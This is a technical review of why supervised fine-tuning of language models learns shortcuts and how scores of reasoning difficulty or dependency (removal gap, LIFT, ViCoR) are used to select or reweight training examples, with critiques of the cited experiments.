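# Reweighting training examples by how much they need reasoning, and its effect on shortcut use in supervised fine-tuning

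## Why standard supervised fine-tuning learns shortcuts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model that has been pretrained on large amounts of text (the base model). A developer collects prompts with answers worth imitating and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. SFT is cheaper and more stable than the main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn a reward.

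A model that learns from example answers may pick up a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but does not justify it and may fail elsewhere. Suppose that in a training set of arithmetic word problems, the word "altogether" appears only where the solution is to add. A model that adds whenever it sees the word gets all of those problems right. But given a problem in which Ann and Bo have 12 apples altogether and Ann has 5, it answers that Bo has 17. In-distribution data, which are test problems of the same kind as the training problems, cannot expose this fault because the cue works there too. The fault can be exposed with shifted data, which differ from the training set in some stated way, here by using "altogether" in subtraction problems.

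One proposed remedy gives more weight to training examples that seem to need reasoning. Whether that can work depends on why the model learns the shortcut, and much of the reason is the loss that SFT minimises.

### What the loss counts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the T tokens of the target answer. The SFT loss on that example is the mean negative log-probability of the target tokens:

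$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A target token adds nothing to the sum if the model assigns it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training moves the parameters, in many small steps, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the dataset.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives each correct token, not on how the model arrived at it. If one model gives the right token 95% because it has worked the problem out, and another gives it 95% because of a keyword, their losses are identical. Any cue that predicts the target can therefore lower the loss, and most datasets contain such cues besides sound reasoning. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They write that minimising this loss over long written reasoning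 compels a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem instead of surface correlations. That would follow if sound reasoning were the only thing in the text that predicted the next token.

### A cue against a weaker but better feature

A logistic model with two adjustable weights can show how a shortcut feature competes with a reasoning feature. Its training set has 100 examples with yes-or-no labels. The shortcut feature agrees with the label in 90 examples and disagrees in the other 10. The reasoning feature agrees in all 100, but it is only 0.2 times as strong in the representation, the internal numbers from which the model computes its answer. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the two products, and converts the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

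Training pulls on each weight, and every example contributes to the pull. Its contribution is the model's current error on that example (one minus the probability it gives the correct label) times the size of the feature, with a minus sign if the feature points the wrong way. At the start both weights are zero and every error is 0.5, so the pulls are:

- on the shortcut, 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40 units;
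- on reasoning, 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 units.

The shortcut's weight therefore grows first. When it reaches about 2.2, the shortcut alone gives 90% confidence. The 90 ordinary examples now have an error of 0.1 each and the ten exceptions 0.9 each, which leaves a pull on reasoning of 0.2 × (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) = 3.6 units. Fitting the shortcut has removed most of the error from which the reasoning feature could have learned. Half of the remaining pull comes from the ten exceptions, a tenth of the data, and reweighting tries to increase their contribution.

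Researchers call the effect gradient starvation, "gradient" being the technical name for the pull. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers two features that both identify a class perfectly, one present in all its members and the other in only a fraction of them. The common feature starves the rare one of gradient, and the trained network has little confidence when it classifies an example with only the rare feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the same effect in two dimensions. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that one coordinate was enough to separate them, the network learned that coordinate and ignored the other.

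Starvation slows the learning of reasoning but doesn't prevent it. In the logistic example, the pull on the reasoning weight is still positive, at 3.6, while the pull on the shortcut weight has dropped to exactly zero, so the reasoning weight catches up with enough further steps. The model starts to get the ten exceptions right only when the reasoning weight is near 7 and the shortcut weight has fallen back to about 1.4. If training stops before then, the model has 90% accuracy and gets every exception wrong.

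Shortcuts are more of a concern in larger networks, for two reasons. The first is that these networks can be biased toward features that are easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can pick it up. In its experiments, deep nonlinear models relied on available features more than the statistically best classifier would. In its theory, this bias is inevitable for a simple nonlinear network with one hidden layer, but not for a linear model like the logistic one above, so that example understates the problem.

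The other reason is that large models can memorize the exceptions. A model with two weights can fit the ten exceptions only by using the reasoning feature, but a model with billions of weights can memorize each one by linking its answer to an incidental detail of its wording. The error on all 100 examples then falls to nearly zero, which removes nearly all of the training signal to use reasoning, and the model still follows the cue on new questions. Giving the exceptions extra weight would speed up either reasoning or memorization, because the loss doesn't favour one over the other.

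### Copying the reasoning without using it

A model can still learn shortcuts when its training targets include reasoning. Developers now often fine-tune on reasoning traces, also known as chains of thought, which are the written intermediate steps before a final answer. Yu and colleagues write such a target as a trace r followed by an answer a. The model learns the probability of the trace given the question, and the probability of the answer given both the question and the trace. Because the answer is conditioned on the question as well as the trace, the model can write a fluent trace and then base its answer on a cue in the question, if that cue already predicts the answer. This can happen with questions about a video, even in a dataset that someone has screened for easy items.

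Averaging the loss over all tokens does little to prevent shortcuts. Suppose a response has 995 trace tokens and 5 answer tokens. If the probability the model gives the correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5, the mean loss rises by only 0.69/1000, or about 0.0007. The model can offset this by lowering its average loss on trace tokens by about the same amount, for example by predicting the teacher's phrasing slightly better. For this reason, SFTKey, a method in the survey by Yu and colleagues, trains only on the answer tokens. This removes the token imbalance, but a cue in the question still predicts the answer tokens just as well as before.

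In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) used a small setting to study how a model can give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning trace. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on two million lines of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. Each line held a question, one intermediate step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. They then corrupted a share of the lines, replacing a number in the question at one rate and a number in the intermediate step at another, and left the answers unchanged. The two rates determine how well the question and the step each predict the answer. To see whether a trained model used the question or the step, they overwrote its intermediate step with a random number and checked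 whether its answer changed.

Models trained on clean data almost always gave the answer that followed from the written step, even though ignoring the step and computing everything from the question would have given the same loss. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation instead of two. When they made the questions harder, models kept using the written step at higher levels of noise. For each level of noise in the questions, there was a threshold of noise in the steps above which models quite suddenly stopped using the steps.

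The model trained with 1% noise in the questions and 10% in the steps went through several stages over 62,500 updates, while its loss fell throughout. It learned the format within the first thousand updates. It then computed answers from the written step and was right about 90% of the time, the most it could achieve this way when one step in ten was corrupt. Next, it spread its guesses almost evenly whenever the question and step disagreed. Finally, it computed the answer directly from the question, ignored the step it had just written, and reached about 99% accuracy. When the two noise rates were swapped, the model kept following the step to the end. The timing of the stages varied across random seeds, and sometimes the final stage did too.

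The model still computes 2 × 9 − 19 when it skips the step, so skipping it is not a shortcut here. The experiment shows that SFT's objective makes the answer depend on the trace only while the trace is the better predictor or the easier one to use, so a good enough cue in the question can lead the model to stop relying on the trace.

Wang and colleagues also tested cues, but this evidence is weaker. They changed the questions to the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, and picked out the test questions where c is 0, 2 or 19, values that narrow down the answer even without a − b. The models' answers depended less on the written step on these questions than on the full test set, and the researchers concluded that the models exploited the cue. But when c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and when c is 19, half of all possible replacements for the step leave the answer unchanged. A model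 that followed its written step perfectly would keep its answer after about 52% of replacements on the cued questions and about 8% on the full set, so some gap would appear even if the models didn't use the cue. The noise experiment avoids this problem because changing the step there always changes the correct answer.

A lot of fine-tuning data contains no reasoning traces, and training on it can make a model stop writing them. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) took four open models that write a trace before answering and fine-tuned them on chemistry questions whose targets held an explanation and an answer but no separate trace. In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a complete, non-empty trace fell to 0% while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss of traces.

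The habit of writing traces also weakened outside chemistry. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-8B in its default format still wrote a valid trace 60% of the time. It answered 80% of all the problems correctly, and 98% of those where a trace was present. The problems on which it kept its trace may have been easier, so the difference does not measure how much the trace helped. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty trace region from the loss, so that training no longer favoured an empty trace, most of the models kept many more of their traces. At least one model, Qwen3-8B, then did worse on chemistry than when it learned from traces written by a teacher model, peaking at 44% to 47% rather than 55%. The test by Twist and colleagues measures only whether a trace exists, which does not establish that the answer depends on it, as the modular arithmetic shows.

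### Whether SFT or its data is to blame

For much of 2025, the common explanation was that SFT as a method memorises. The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. SFT lowered success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, where the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right", SFT lowered success from 80.8% to 1.3% and RL raised it to 91.8%. However, the RL runs started from a model that had already been through SFT, so the results don't compare RL alone with SFT. Chu and colleagues found that RL needed this first stage to get a stable output format.

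In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) identified what fine-tuned models had memorised. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After SFT on answers alone, their Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but 0% of those whose prompt renamed the moves as numbers or letters. They then tested it in a "fake environment", where the prompt called for the new names but only the old ones worked. The model succeeded 93% of the time, which shows that it could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instruction, because the instruction had never varied in training. This test measures the shortcut directly, which most other work in the dispute does not do.

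A simple fix was to use random words for the four moves in each training example. Success on renamed moves rose to between 84% and 92%, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. But the model did not get better at Sokoban. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, success fell from 19% to 9%. It reached 40% only when Lin and colleagues combined varied prompts with reasoning traces, which also gave at least 97% on renamed moves. Their RL run reached 10% on the hardest puzzles and between 55% and 76% on renamed moves. The figures for every method are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its average on the same tests. The traces also came from a model that RL had already trained on the task.

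Three papers from 2026 extend the defence of SFT to ordinary reasoning benchmarks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that generalisation depends on training length. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long traces. After one pass through the data, the model showed the usual pattern of improving at maths with little or no gain elsewhere. Over eight passes, several scores outside maths dipped and then rose above the base model's level, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, went from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on the same problems with the traces removed gave only 48.3%. Training on traces from a toy arithmetic game gave 53.0%, which suggests that the model had learned ways of working, such as checking and backtracking, along with the maths.

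Weaker models gained little or got worse on the same data and produced long-winded responses, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that they had imitated the surface form of reasoning. Resistance to harmful requests also declined. Longer training helped here, whereas in the modular arithmetic experiment it made the answer stop depending on the trace. The two results are compatible because Ren and colleagues kept only traces with correct final answers and measured accuracy, which also rose in the arithmetic experiment.

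Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT far less data than RL. RL generates eight attempts per question, while the usual SFT set holds one correct response. On twelve reasoning tasks outside maths, RL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one response per question scored lower than RL. With about 138,000 responses, the number used in RL, SFT matched RL's score. About 98,000 of those were wrong-answer traces, whose final answer does not match the reference. Adding them improved the result, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps are sound. The best mixture of responses scored higher than RL, but 90% of them came from an RL-trained model, so the result still depended on the search done during RL training.

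*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) reports that the style of the traces matters too. Plain SFT on expert solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on hard maths problems from 31.5% to 24.3%. The researchers then had the base model rewrite each solution piece by piece with the expert version in view. They accepted or rejected each rewrite using a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns high probability. With the same loss and only the data changed, SFT on the rewritten traces reached 49.5%, ahead of two RL methods at 45.7% and 47.0%.

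Together, these results show that SFT can generalise. They are much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because only Lin and colleagues, in this exchange, measured whether a model had stopped using one. Higher accuracy on other benchmarks is an improvement, but a model can achieve it and still use a shortcut wherever the shortcut's cue appears.

RL does not protect against shortcuts when the data contain a strong enough cue. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found this while studying theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. They asked a language model to propose simple rules that might give the answers away, and counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. Using this test and a check for telltale wording, they flagged four of eight popular datasets.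 The worst was Hi-ToM, a collection of stories about who thinks an object is where. Always answering with the object's location when the outermost character in the question leaves the scene scores 95%.

They then trained models of two sizes on ExploreToM, another of the shortcut-prone datasets, and tested them on held-out ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training on ExploreToM | 3B model, ExploreToM | 3B model, Hi-ToM | 7B model, ExploreToM | 7B model, Hi-ToM |
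|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| SFT on answers | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| RL with traces | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| RL without traces | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

Every method raised in-distribution accuracy above 93% but made the model worse on the shifted data than it was before training. Zhong and colleagues also report that models trained on shortcut-prone data failed to give a logically sound trace about 90% of the time, and that an automated judge rated their traces below those of the untrained model. RL rewards a correct final answer, so a model that gets the answer from a cue earns the reward whatever its trace contains. The low scores on Hi-ToM show that the models had learned nothing they could apply to it, but don't quite show how well the models reason, because Hi-ToM is easy to solve with a rule of its own.

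RL with traces beat SFT on the datasets that passed the audit. On OpenToM, a set of long-form narratives, the 7B model scored 89.1% after RL with traces and 83.1% after SFT. Models trained on OpenToM and tested on ToMATO, a different clean dataset, scored 70.4% after RL and 56.8% after SFT, compared with 67.5% for the untrained model. However, SFT used only answers, and RL without traces scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below SFT. Much of the advantage that Zhong and colleagues credit to RL may therefore come from the written reasoning. Separating the two effects would require a run of SFT on traces.

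## Scoring how much an example needs reasoning

Researchers use two kinds of score to find training examples that need reasoning, and the two are easy to confuse. A difficulty score measures how hard an example is for a given model. A dependency score measures how much the answer's probability relies on the reasoning or the evidence, and researchers compute it by removing or altering that reasoning or evidence. A question about an obscure date is difficult, but reasoning won't produce the answer. A three-step sum is easy for a model that writes out the steps, but the same model may almost never get it right without them.

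### Difficulty scores

Four difficulty scores are in common use. They require different amounts of compute because a model can score a text much faster than it can write one. Scoring runs the model once over a finished text to get the probability of every token, while generation needs a new pass for each token.

| Score | Formula | Cost per example | What raises it besides a need for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
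| Failure rate | 1 − c/k, where c of k sampled answers are correct | k generated answers | Wrong labels, rare facts, an answer format that the checker rejects |
| Loss, or perplexity | The SFT loss L; perplexity is e^L | One scoring pass | Wrong labels, rare facts, unfamiliar wording or layout |
| Answer entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over the possible answer tokens | One scoring pass | Rare facts, ambiguous questions |
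| Trace length | Number of tokens in the trace | Nothing if the data include a trace, otherwise one generation | Verbosity, repeated checking, failed attempts |

Researchers have also tracked how an example's loss changes between passes through the data, compared the loss on its reasoning trace with the loss on its answer, and measured the size of its gradient.

Failure rate is the most direct of the four. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes an exam-focused maths model, sampled four solutions to each question and kept the correct ones, which left about 350,000 traces for around 100,000 questions. It then fine-tuned on questions with four correct solutions first and on those with only one last. Questions with no correct solution dropped out, so the data lost the hardest problems along with any whose reference answer was wrong. Four samples also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.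 If the model solves a question half the time, there is a one in eight chance that its four solutions will be all correct or all wrong.

Loss takes much less compute, but on a reasoning trace it depends heavily on how the trace is written. Long traces contain abandoned attempts and second thoughts, which raise perplexity whether or not the problem is hard. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the base model's loss on only the first 100 tokens of each trace, where the teacher model usually restates the problem. This loss correlated poorly with difficulty, as rated by another language model. They then shifted the base model's weights in a random direction until the curve of average loss stopped bending upwards. The shifted model's loss on the same tokens separated hard problems from easy ones well.

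Jin and colleagues also compared teachers on a fixed set of problems, and the teachers whose restatements had the lowest average unshifted loss produced the best students. The base model's loss therefore seems to measure how familiar the teacher's phrasing is. A model trained on only 5,000 maths examples with their full method matched one trained on 89,000. The method also chose the teacher and spread the selection across different types of problem, so the difficulty score alone can't explain the result.

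Answer entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability when it has to answer immediately. An even split over ten options gives an entropy of 2.3 nats, while 90% on one option and 10% on another gives 0.33. The calculation doesn't use the reference answer, so a wrong label cannot raise the score. It also means that confident mistakes score low, including those a model makes by answering from a cue.

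Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, tested how well entropy predicts errors on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). For Phi-4, the AUC was 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in maths. They also used a larger model to estimate how many reasoning steps each question needs. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025) ran a similar analysis in *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*. The table gives the AUC at each level of required reasoning.

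| Model | Source | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Sychev and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 72B | Sychev and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | Goncharov and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4-mini | Goncharov and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Goncharov and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

In every row, entropy predicts errors least well on the questions that need the most reasoning, which are the ones a reweighting method is meant to find. The two rows for Phi-4 differ widely on the same dataset, so the score seems sensitive to how researchers obtain it. The judge's estimate of required reasoning barely predicted errors in the analysis by Goncharov and colleagues, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.57. If the judge's labels are reasonably accurate, the number of steps a question needs is largely unrelated to how hard it is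 for the model.

The evidence for trace length as a measure of reasoning is mixed. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compared the length of a model's traces on maze problems with the number of operations a standard search algorithm needs to solve the same mazes. On mazes unlike the training data, the correlation was 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that trace length partly follows difficulty on problems close to the training distribution, but not on problems with a different structure.

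On ordinary maths benchmarks, by contrast, models write longer traces for harder questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this by sorting questions into three groups by the model's success rate. The results are compatible if those benchmarks resemble what the models saw in training. Even there, length partly reflects failure, since *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) found that traces ending in a wrong answer are typically longer.

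The reasoning length that works best for a task can differ from the length a model produces. *Critical Thinking* (2025) varied how many sequential steps artificial tasks required and how many distinct states they contained. The best length rose strongly with the number of steps but hardly at all with the number of states, so even a well-chosen length reflects only one kind of complexity.

### Giving traces only to the uncertain questions

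Goncharov and colleagues used answer entropy to decide whether to train on each example with a bare answer or a reasoning trace. Before training, the model answers every question directly with a single token. The researchers use the entropy of that token to divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. Their text describes three equal groups, but their algorithm puts a quarter of the data in the easy group, half in the medium and a quarter in the hard. The model then trains for five epochs on the easy and medium questions with bare answers, and for five more on the hard questions with reasoning traces from larger models.

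This method changes the training targets rather than the example weights. Like reweighting, it assumes that a difficulty score can identify which examples need reasoning. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro after ten epochs and the number of tokens that Qwen2.5-3B processed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4-mini | Tokens (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 42% | 55% | 29,000 |
| Answers only, easy to hard | 45% | 54% | 29,000 |
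| Traces for all questions | 49% | 63% | 1.97 million |
| Traces for easy and medium questions only | 47% | 58% | 1.5 million |
| Traces for hard questions only | 50% | 60% | 399,000 |

Most of the entropy split's advantage over answer-only training comes from including reasoning traces. The gap is largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 13% after answer-only training, 79% after training on traces for every question, and 82% with the entropy split.

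The last two rows of the table provide a better test of the score. Traces for the hard questions beat traces for the easy and medium ones by two or three points while using about a quarter of the tokens. This favours the entropy split, but the test set held at most about 2,400 questions, so sampling error could account for much of the gap. Goncharov and colleagues also didn't try giving traces to a random third of the questions, which would show whether entropy had picked the right ones. A high-entropy group will contain questions that need a rare fact as well as questions that need several steps, and a teacher's trace can help with the first kind too because it states the fact.

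### The removal gap

A dependency score compares the answer's probability with and without the reasoning. Write q for the question, r for the trace and a for the reference answer. The simplest such score is the removal gap:

$$G = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

If the data already include a trace, computing the score takes two scoring passes and no generation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a question asks whether Julius Caesar could have read a printed newspaper. The trace gives the date of his death and the century in which printed newspapers appeared, and the answer is no. A model might give "no" a probability of 0.90 without the trace, because questions of this sort usually have that answer, and 0.99 with it. The gap in log probability is log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1.

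The other question is about a shop that has 17 boxes of 12 pens, sells 58 pens and throws away 9 dry ones. The trace is 17 × 12 = 204, then 204 − 58 = 146, then 146 − 9 = 137. Suppose the model gives 137 a probability of 0.02 without the trace and 0.98 with it. The gap is log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, so the trace makes the answer 49 times as likely.

The removal gap is the loss on the answer without the trace minus the loss with it. Since a loss can't be negative, the gap can never exceed the loss without the trace. An answer that the model can guess without the trace therefore always has a small gap, which makes the score useful against shortcuts. In the word problems where "altogether" usually signals addition, a model that follows the cue might give the right answer a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary problem and 0.05 on an exception. If the trace brings both to 0.97, the gaps are 0.02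 and 3.0, so the exception has a much larger gap. But this works only if the model that computes the score has already learned the cue. For a base model that hasn't, both problems may have a large gap.

Difficulty and dependency can be combined in a table if difficulty is defined as the model's failure rate when it is allowed to write out its reasoning.

| | Answer depends on the reasoning | Answer doesn't depend on the reasoning |
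|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | The pens question: nearly always right with written steps, nearly always wrong without | The newspaper question: right either way |
| **Hard** | A competition problem that the model solves once in eight attempts, and never without working | The year a small village opened its first post office: wrong either way, unless the model happens to know |

A difficulty score is high for everything in the bottom row, including rare facts and wrong labels as well as competition problems. A dependency score is high for everything in the left column, including examples that the model already handles well, so researchers still have to decide which of the two left-hand cells to weight more heavily.

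A trace that states the answer inflates the removal gap. If the trace for the pens question were "The moon is grey, so the answer is 137", the model could copy the number and the gap would still be close to 3.9. Deleting a final "so the answer is" sentence isn't enough, because a trace's last calculation contains the answer too. An example with a wrong reference answer can also score highly if its trace leads to that answer.

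Examining each step in turn is more informative. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* tracks a model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, as the model reads more of a solution. In traces that reached a correct answer, entropy fell with each step and stayed lower than in traces that reached a wrong one. Most of the drop came in the early steps of human solutions, but it was spread more evenly across the models' own correct traces.

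Researchers can also corrupt a step. If 17 × 12 = 204 becomes 17 × 12 = 214 and the rest of the trace stays the same, the model can still copy the answer, 137, from the last line, so the score for that step will be near zero even though the calculation depends on it. If the model instead rewrites everything after the corrupted step, it gets 156 and then 147, and the probability of 137 falls sharply. However, this requires generating new text for every step.

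### Scoring and training with replaced steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, turned this idea into a training method. LIFT stands for Likelihood-Based Intervention Faithfulness Training, where "faithfulness" means that the answer depends on the written steps. The researchers collected about 350,000 facts and arithmetic equations and grouped them into 5,000 clusters by meaning. For each step of a trace, they find the most similar cluster, take the fact in it that is least similar to the step, and have the model rewrite that fact in the style of the original. A calculation about pens might become an unrelated sum. The model then writes a new continuation, and the score for step i is

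$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the altered trace with its new continuation and a is the answer that the model originally gave.

The altered traces themselves become the training data. Swaroop and colleagues keep those with scores between 0.5 and 8, that is, where the change made the original answer between about 1.6 and 3,000 times less likely. Below that range the model had usually ignored or corrected the false step, and above it the text was usually incoherent. They rescale the scores to a weight w between 0.05 and 1 and assign weights to tokens as follows:

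- zero for the prompt and for every reasoning token up to and including the replaced step, so that the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts;
- w for each reasoning token after the replaced step;
- η × w for each answer token, where η sets how much accuracy matters and varies by model and dataset.

In the published loss, however, w has no effect. The formula divides each example's weighted loss by the sum of that example's token weights. With ℓ for the loss on a token and n for the number of tokens of each type, that gives

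$$\frac{w\left(\sum_{\text{reasoning}} \ell + \eta \sum_{\text{answer}} \ell\right)}{w\left(n_{\text{reasoning}} + \eta\, n_{\text{answer}}\right)}$$

and w cancels. If the code follows the formula, a trace with a score of 7 counts no more than one with a score of 1. The score then decides only which traces enter the training set and which of them end with a reference answer.

The table compares models trained with LIFT to models trained with plain SFT on answers alone. Both wrote out their reasoning in the test. Each cell shows the change from plain SFT to LIFT. The dependency score is the mean of sᵢ over the steps. StrategyQA is a set of true-or-false questions that require combining facts.

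| Model | GSM8K dependency | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA dependency | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

Dependency rose in every case. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, which seems inconsistent with Mistral's nine-point fall on GSM8K, where the two error ranges don't overlap. They also checked a score that involves no false facts. It measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the trace is cut off before a given step. If the cut comes before the first step, the score equals the removal gap. This score also rose for all three models, so the change isn't just a learned reaction to strange sentences.

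The score is a gap between two probabilities, so it can rise because the model makes better use of its trace or because it has become worse at answering without one. Swaroop and colleagues tested direct answers only for the plain SFT models, so their results can't separate these explanations. The comparison also lacks a model trained on randomly chosen traces, so it is unclear whether the scores contributed anything beyond training on altered traces in general.

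An example from Swaroop and colleagues shows why low dependency doesn't always mean a shortcut. The question asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral, and the prompt explains that the music is energetic and that funerals are sombre. Before LIFT, replacing any step of the trace changed nothing, and they conclude that the model had chosen its answer before writing the reasoning. But the steps only repeat what the prompt contains, so a sound reasoner wouldn't need them either. After LIFT, replacing a step made the correct answer about 20 times less likely, even though the prompt still held all the facts. On a question like this, depending more on the trace also makes the model easier to mislead with one false sentence.

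Putting less weight on the answer tokens raised dependency but lowered accuracy. With no weight on them, Qwen3-8B reached a dependency score of 3.14 on GSM8K but only 39% accuracy. Half the usual weight gave 1.81 and 82%, and the full weight gave 1.33 and 87%. LIFT's design makes some conflict between the two goals likely, because it pairs the correct answer with reasoning traces that contain errors. The reasoning tokens train the model to follow a false step, while the answer tokens train it to give the right answer anyway.

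This procedure takes a lot of compute. A trace with n steps needs n scoring passes and n new continuations, and each fact also has to be rewritten. For 1,000 prompts, producing the data took about 24 hours for each of the two larger models, while fine-tuning took about ten minutes.

### Removing the image

*ViCoR* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dependency score for medical models that answer questions about scans. The score is meant to find examples whose training signal comes from the image and not from regularities in the text. It compares gradients, which determine how training changes the model's weights. The visual counterpart of the removal gap would instead measure how much the loss rises without the image.

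The method computes the gradient of the answer loss twice, once with the real image and once with the average of all the training images, which carries no information about the particular patient. Call the gradient with the average image g_s, for shortcut, and call the difference between the two g_Δ. With E_s and E_Δ for their lengths, the visual necessity score is

$$S = E_\Delta \times \log\left(1 + \frac{E_s}{E_\Delta}\right) \times \left(1 - \cos(g_\Delta, g_s)\right)$$

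The ratio has upper and lower limits, and the score is zero if E_Δ is negligible. The logarithm is 0.69 when the two lengths are equal and 1.39 when the shortcut gradient is three times as long, so a stronger pull from the text alone raises the score. The last factor is 0 if the image pulls in the same direction as the text, 1 if it pulls at right angles, and 2 if it pulls the opposite way.

If the model can already read the answer from the scan, the real image removes the error, so g_Δ cancels g_s and the last factor is 2. If the label is wrong and the scan contradicts it, the real image makes the error larger, g_Δ points roughly the same way as g_s, and the score falls towards zero. The score can therefore be high for examples that depend on the image but are easy, and it offers some protection against bad labels. A trace that gives away the answer lowers this score, because the trace is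 present in both calculations and leaves the image with nothing to add. The same trace raises the removal gap.

Gan and colleagues multiply the score by a factor that favours short answers written in standard clinical terms, remove near-duplicates, and keep the top 20% of examples. This is the coarsest form of weighting, since each example counts fully or not at all. Scoring requires two backward passes (the computation that produces a gradient) per example and took 6.7 hours for a pool of 60,000.

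The ViCoR score only weakly predicts whether an example needs its image. The researchers measured how much the base model's loss rose when they removed the image or swapped it for another, then compared the top 30% of examples on this measure with the bottom 30%. The ViCoR score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.609. The length of g_Δ alone reached 0.604, and plain loss, a difficulty score, reached 0.566.

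Training on the selected examples gave better results than that would suggest. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three datasets and tested them on four outside benchmarks. In all six combinations, training on the selected 20% gave a higher average score than training on the full data or on 20% chosen by any other method they tested. The margin over the best rival method was clearly above zero in four of the six. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-VL-4B fine-tuned on one of the datasets, GEMeX-ThinkVG, with different ways of selecting examples.

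| Training examples | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 62.3 |
| Random 20% | 61.6 |
| 20% with the largest loss increase without the image | 61.1 |
| 20% with the longest g_Δ | 60.9 |
| 20% by answer style and variety only | 60.1 |
| 20% by the full method | 65.5 |

The visual counterpart of the removal gap did slightly worse than random selection. Each of the other ingredients also did worse than random when used alone, and only the combination did better. The combination may help, but another of the paper's results suggests caution. Removing the rule that sets negligible scores to zero lowered the average from 65.5 to 62.2. That rule affects only examples that were unlikely to be in the top 20%, and halving or doubling its threshold changed less than 1% of the selected examples. A three-point drop from such a small change suggests that training results vary by a few points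 for other reasons, and the gain over the full data on this dataset is also about three points.

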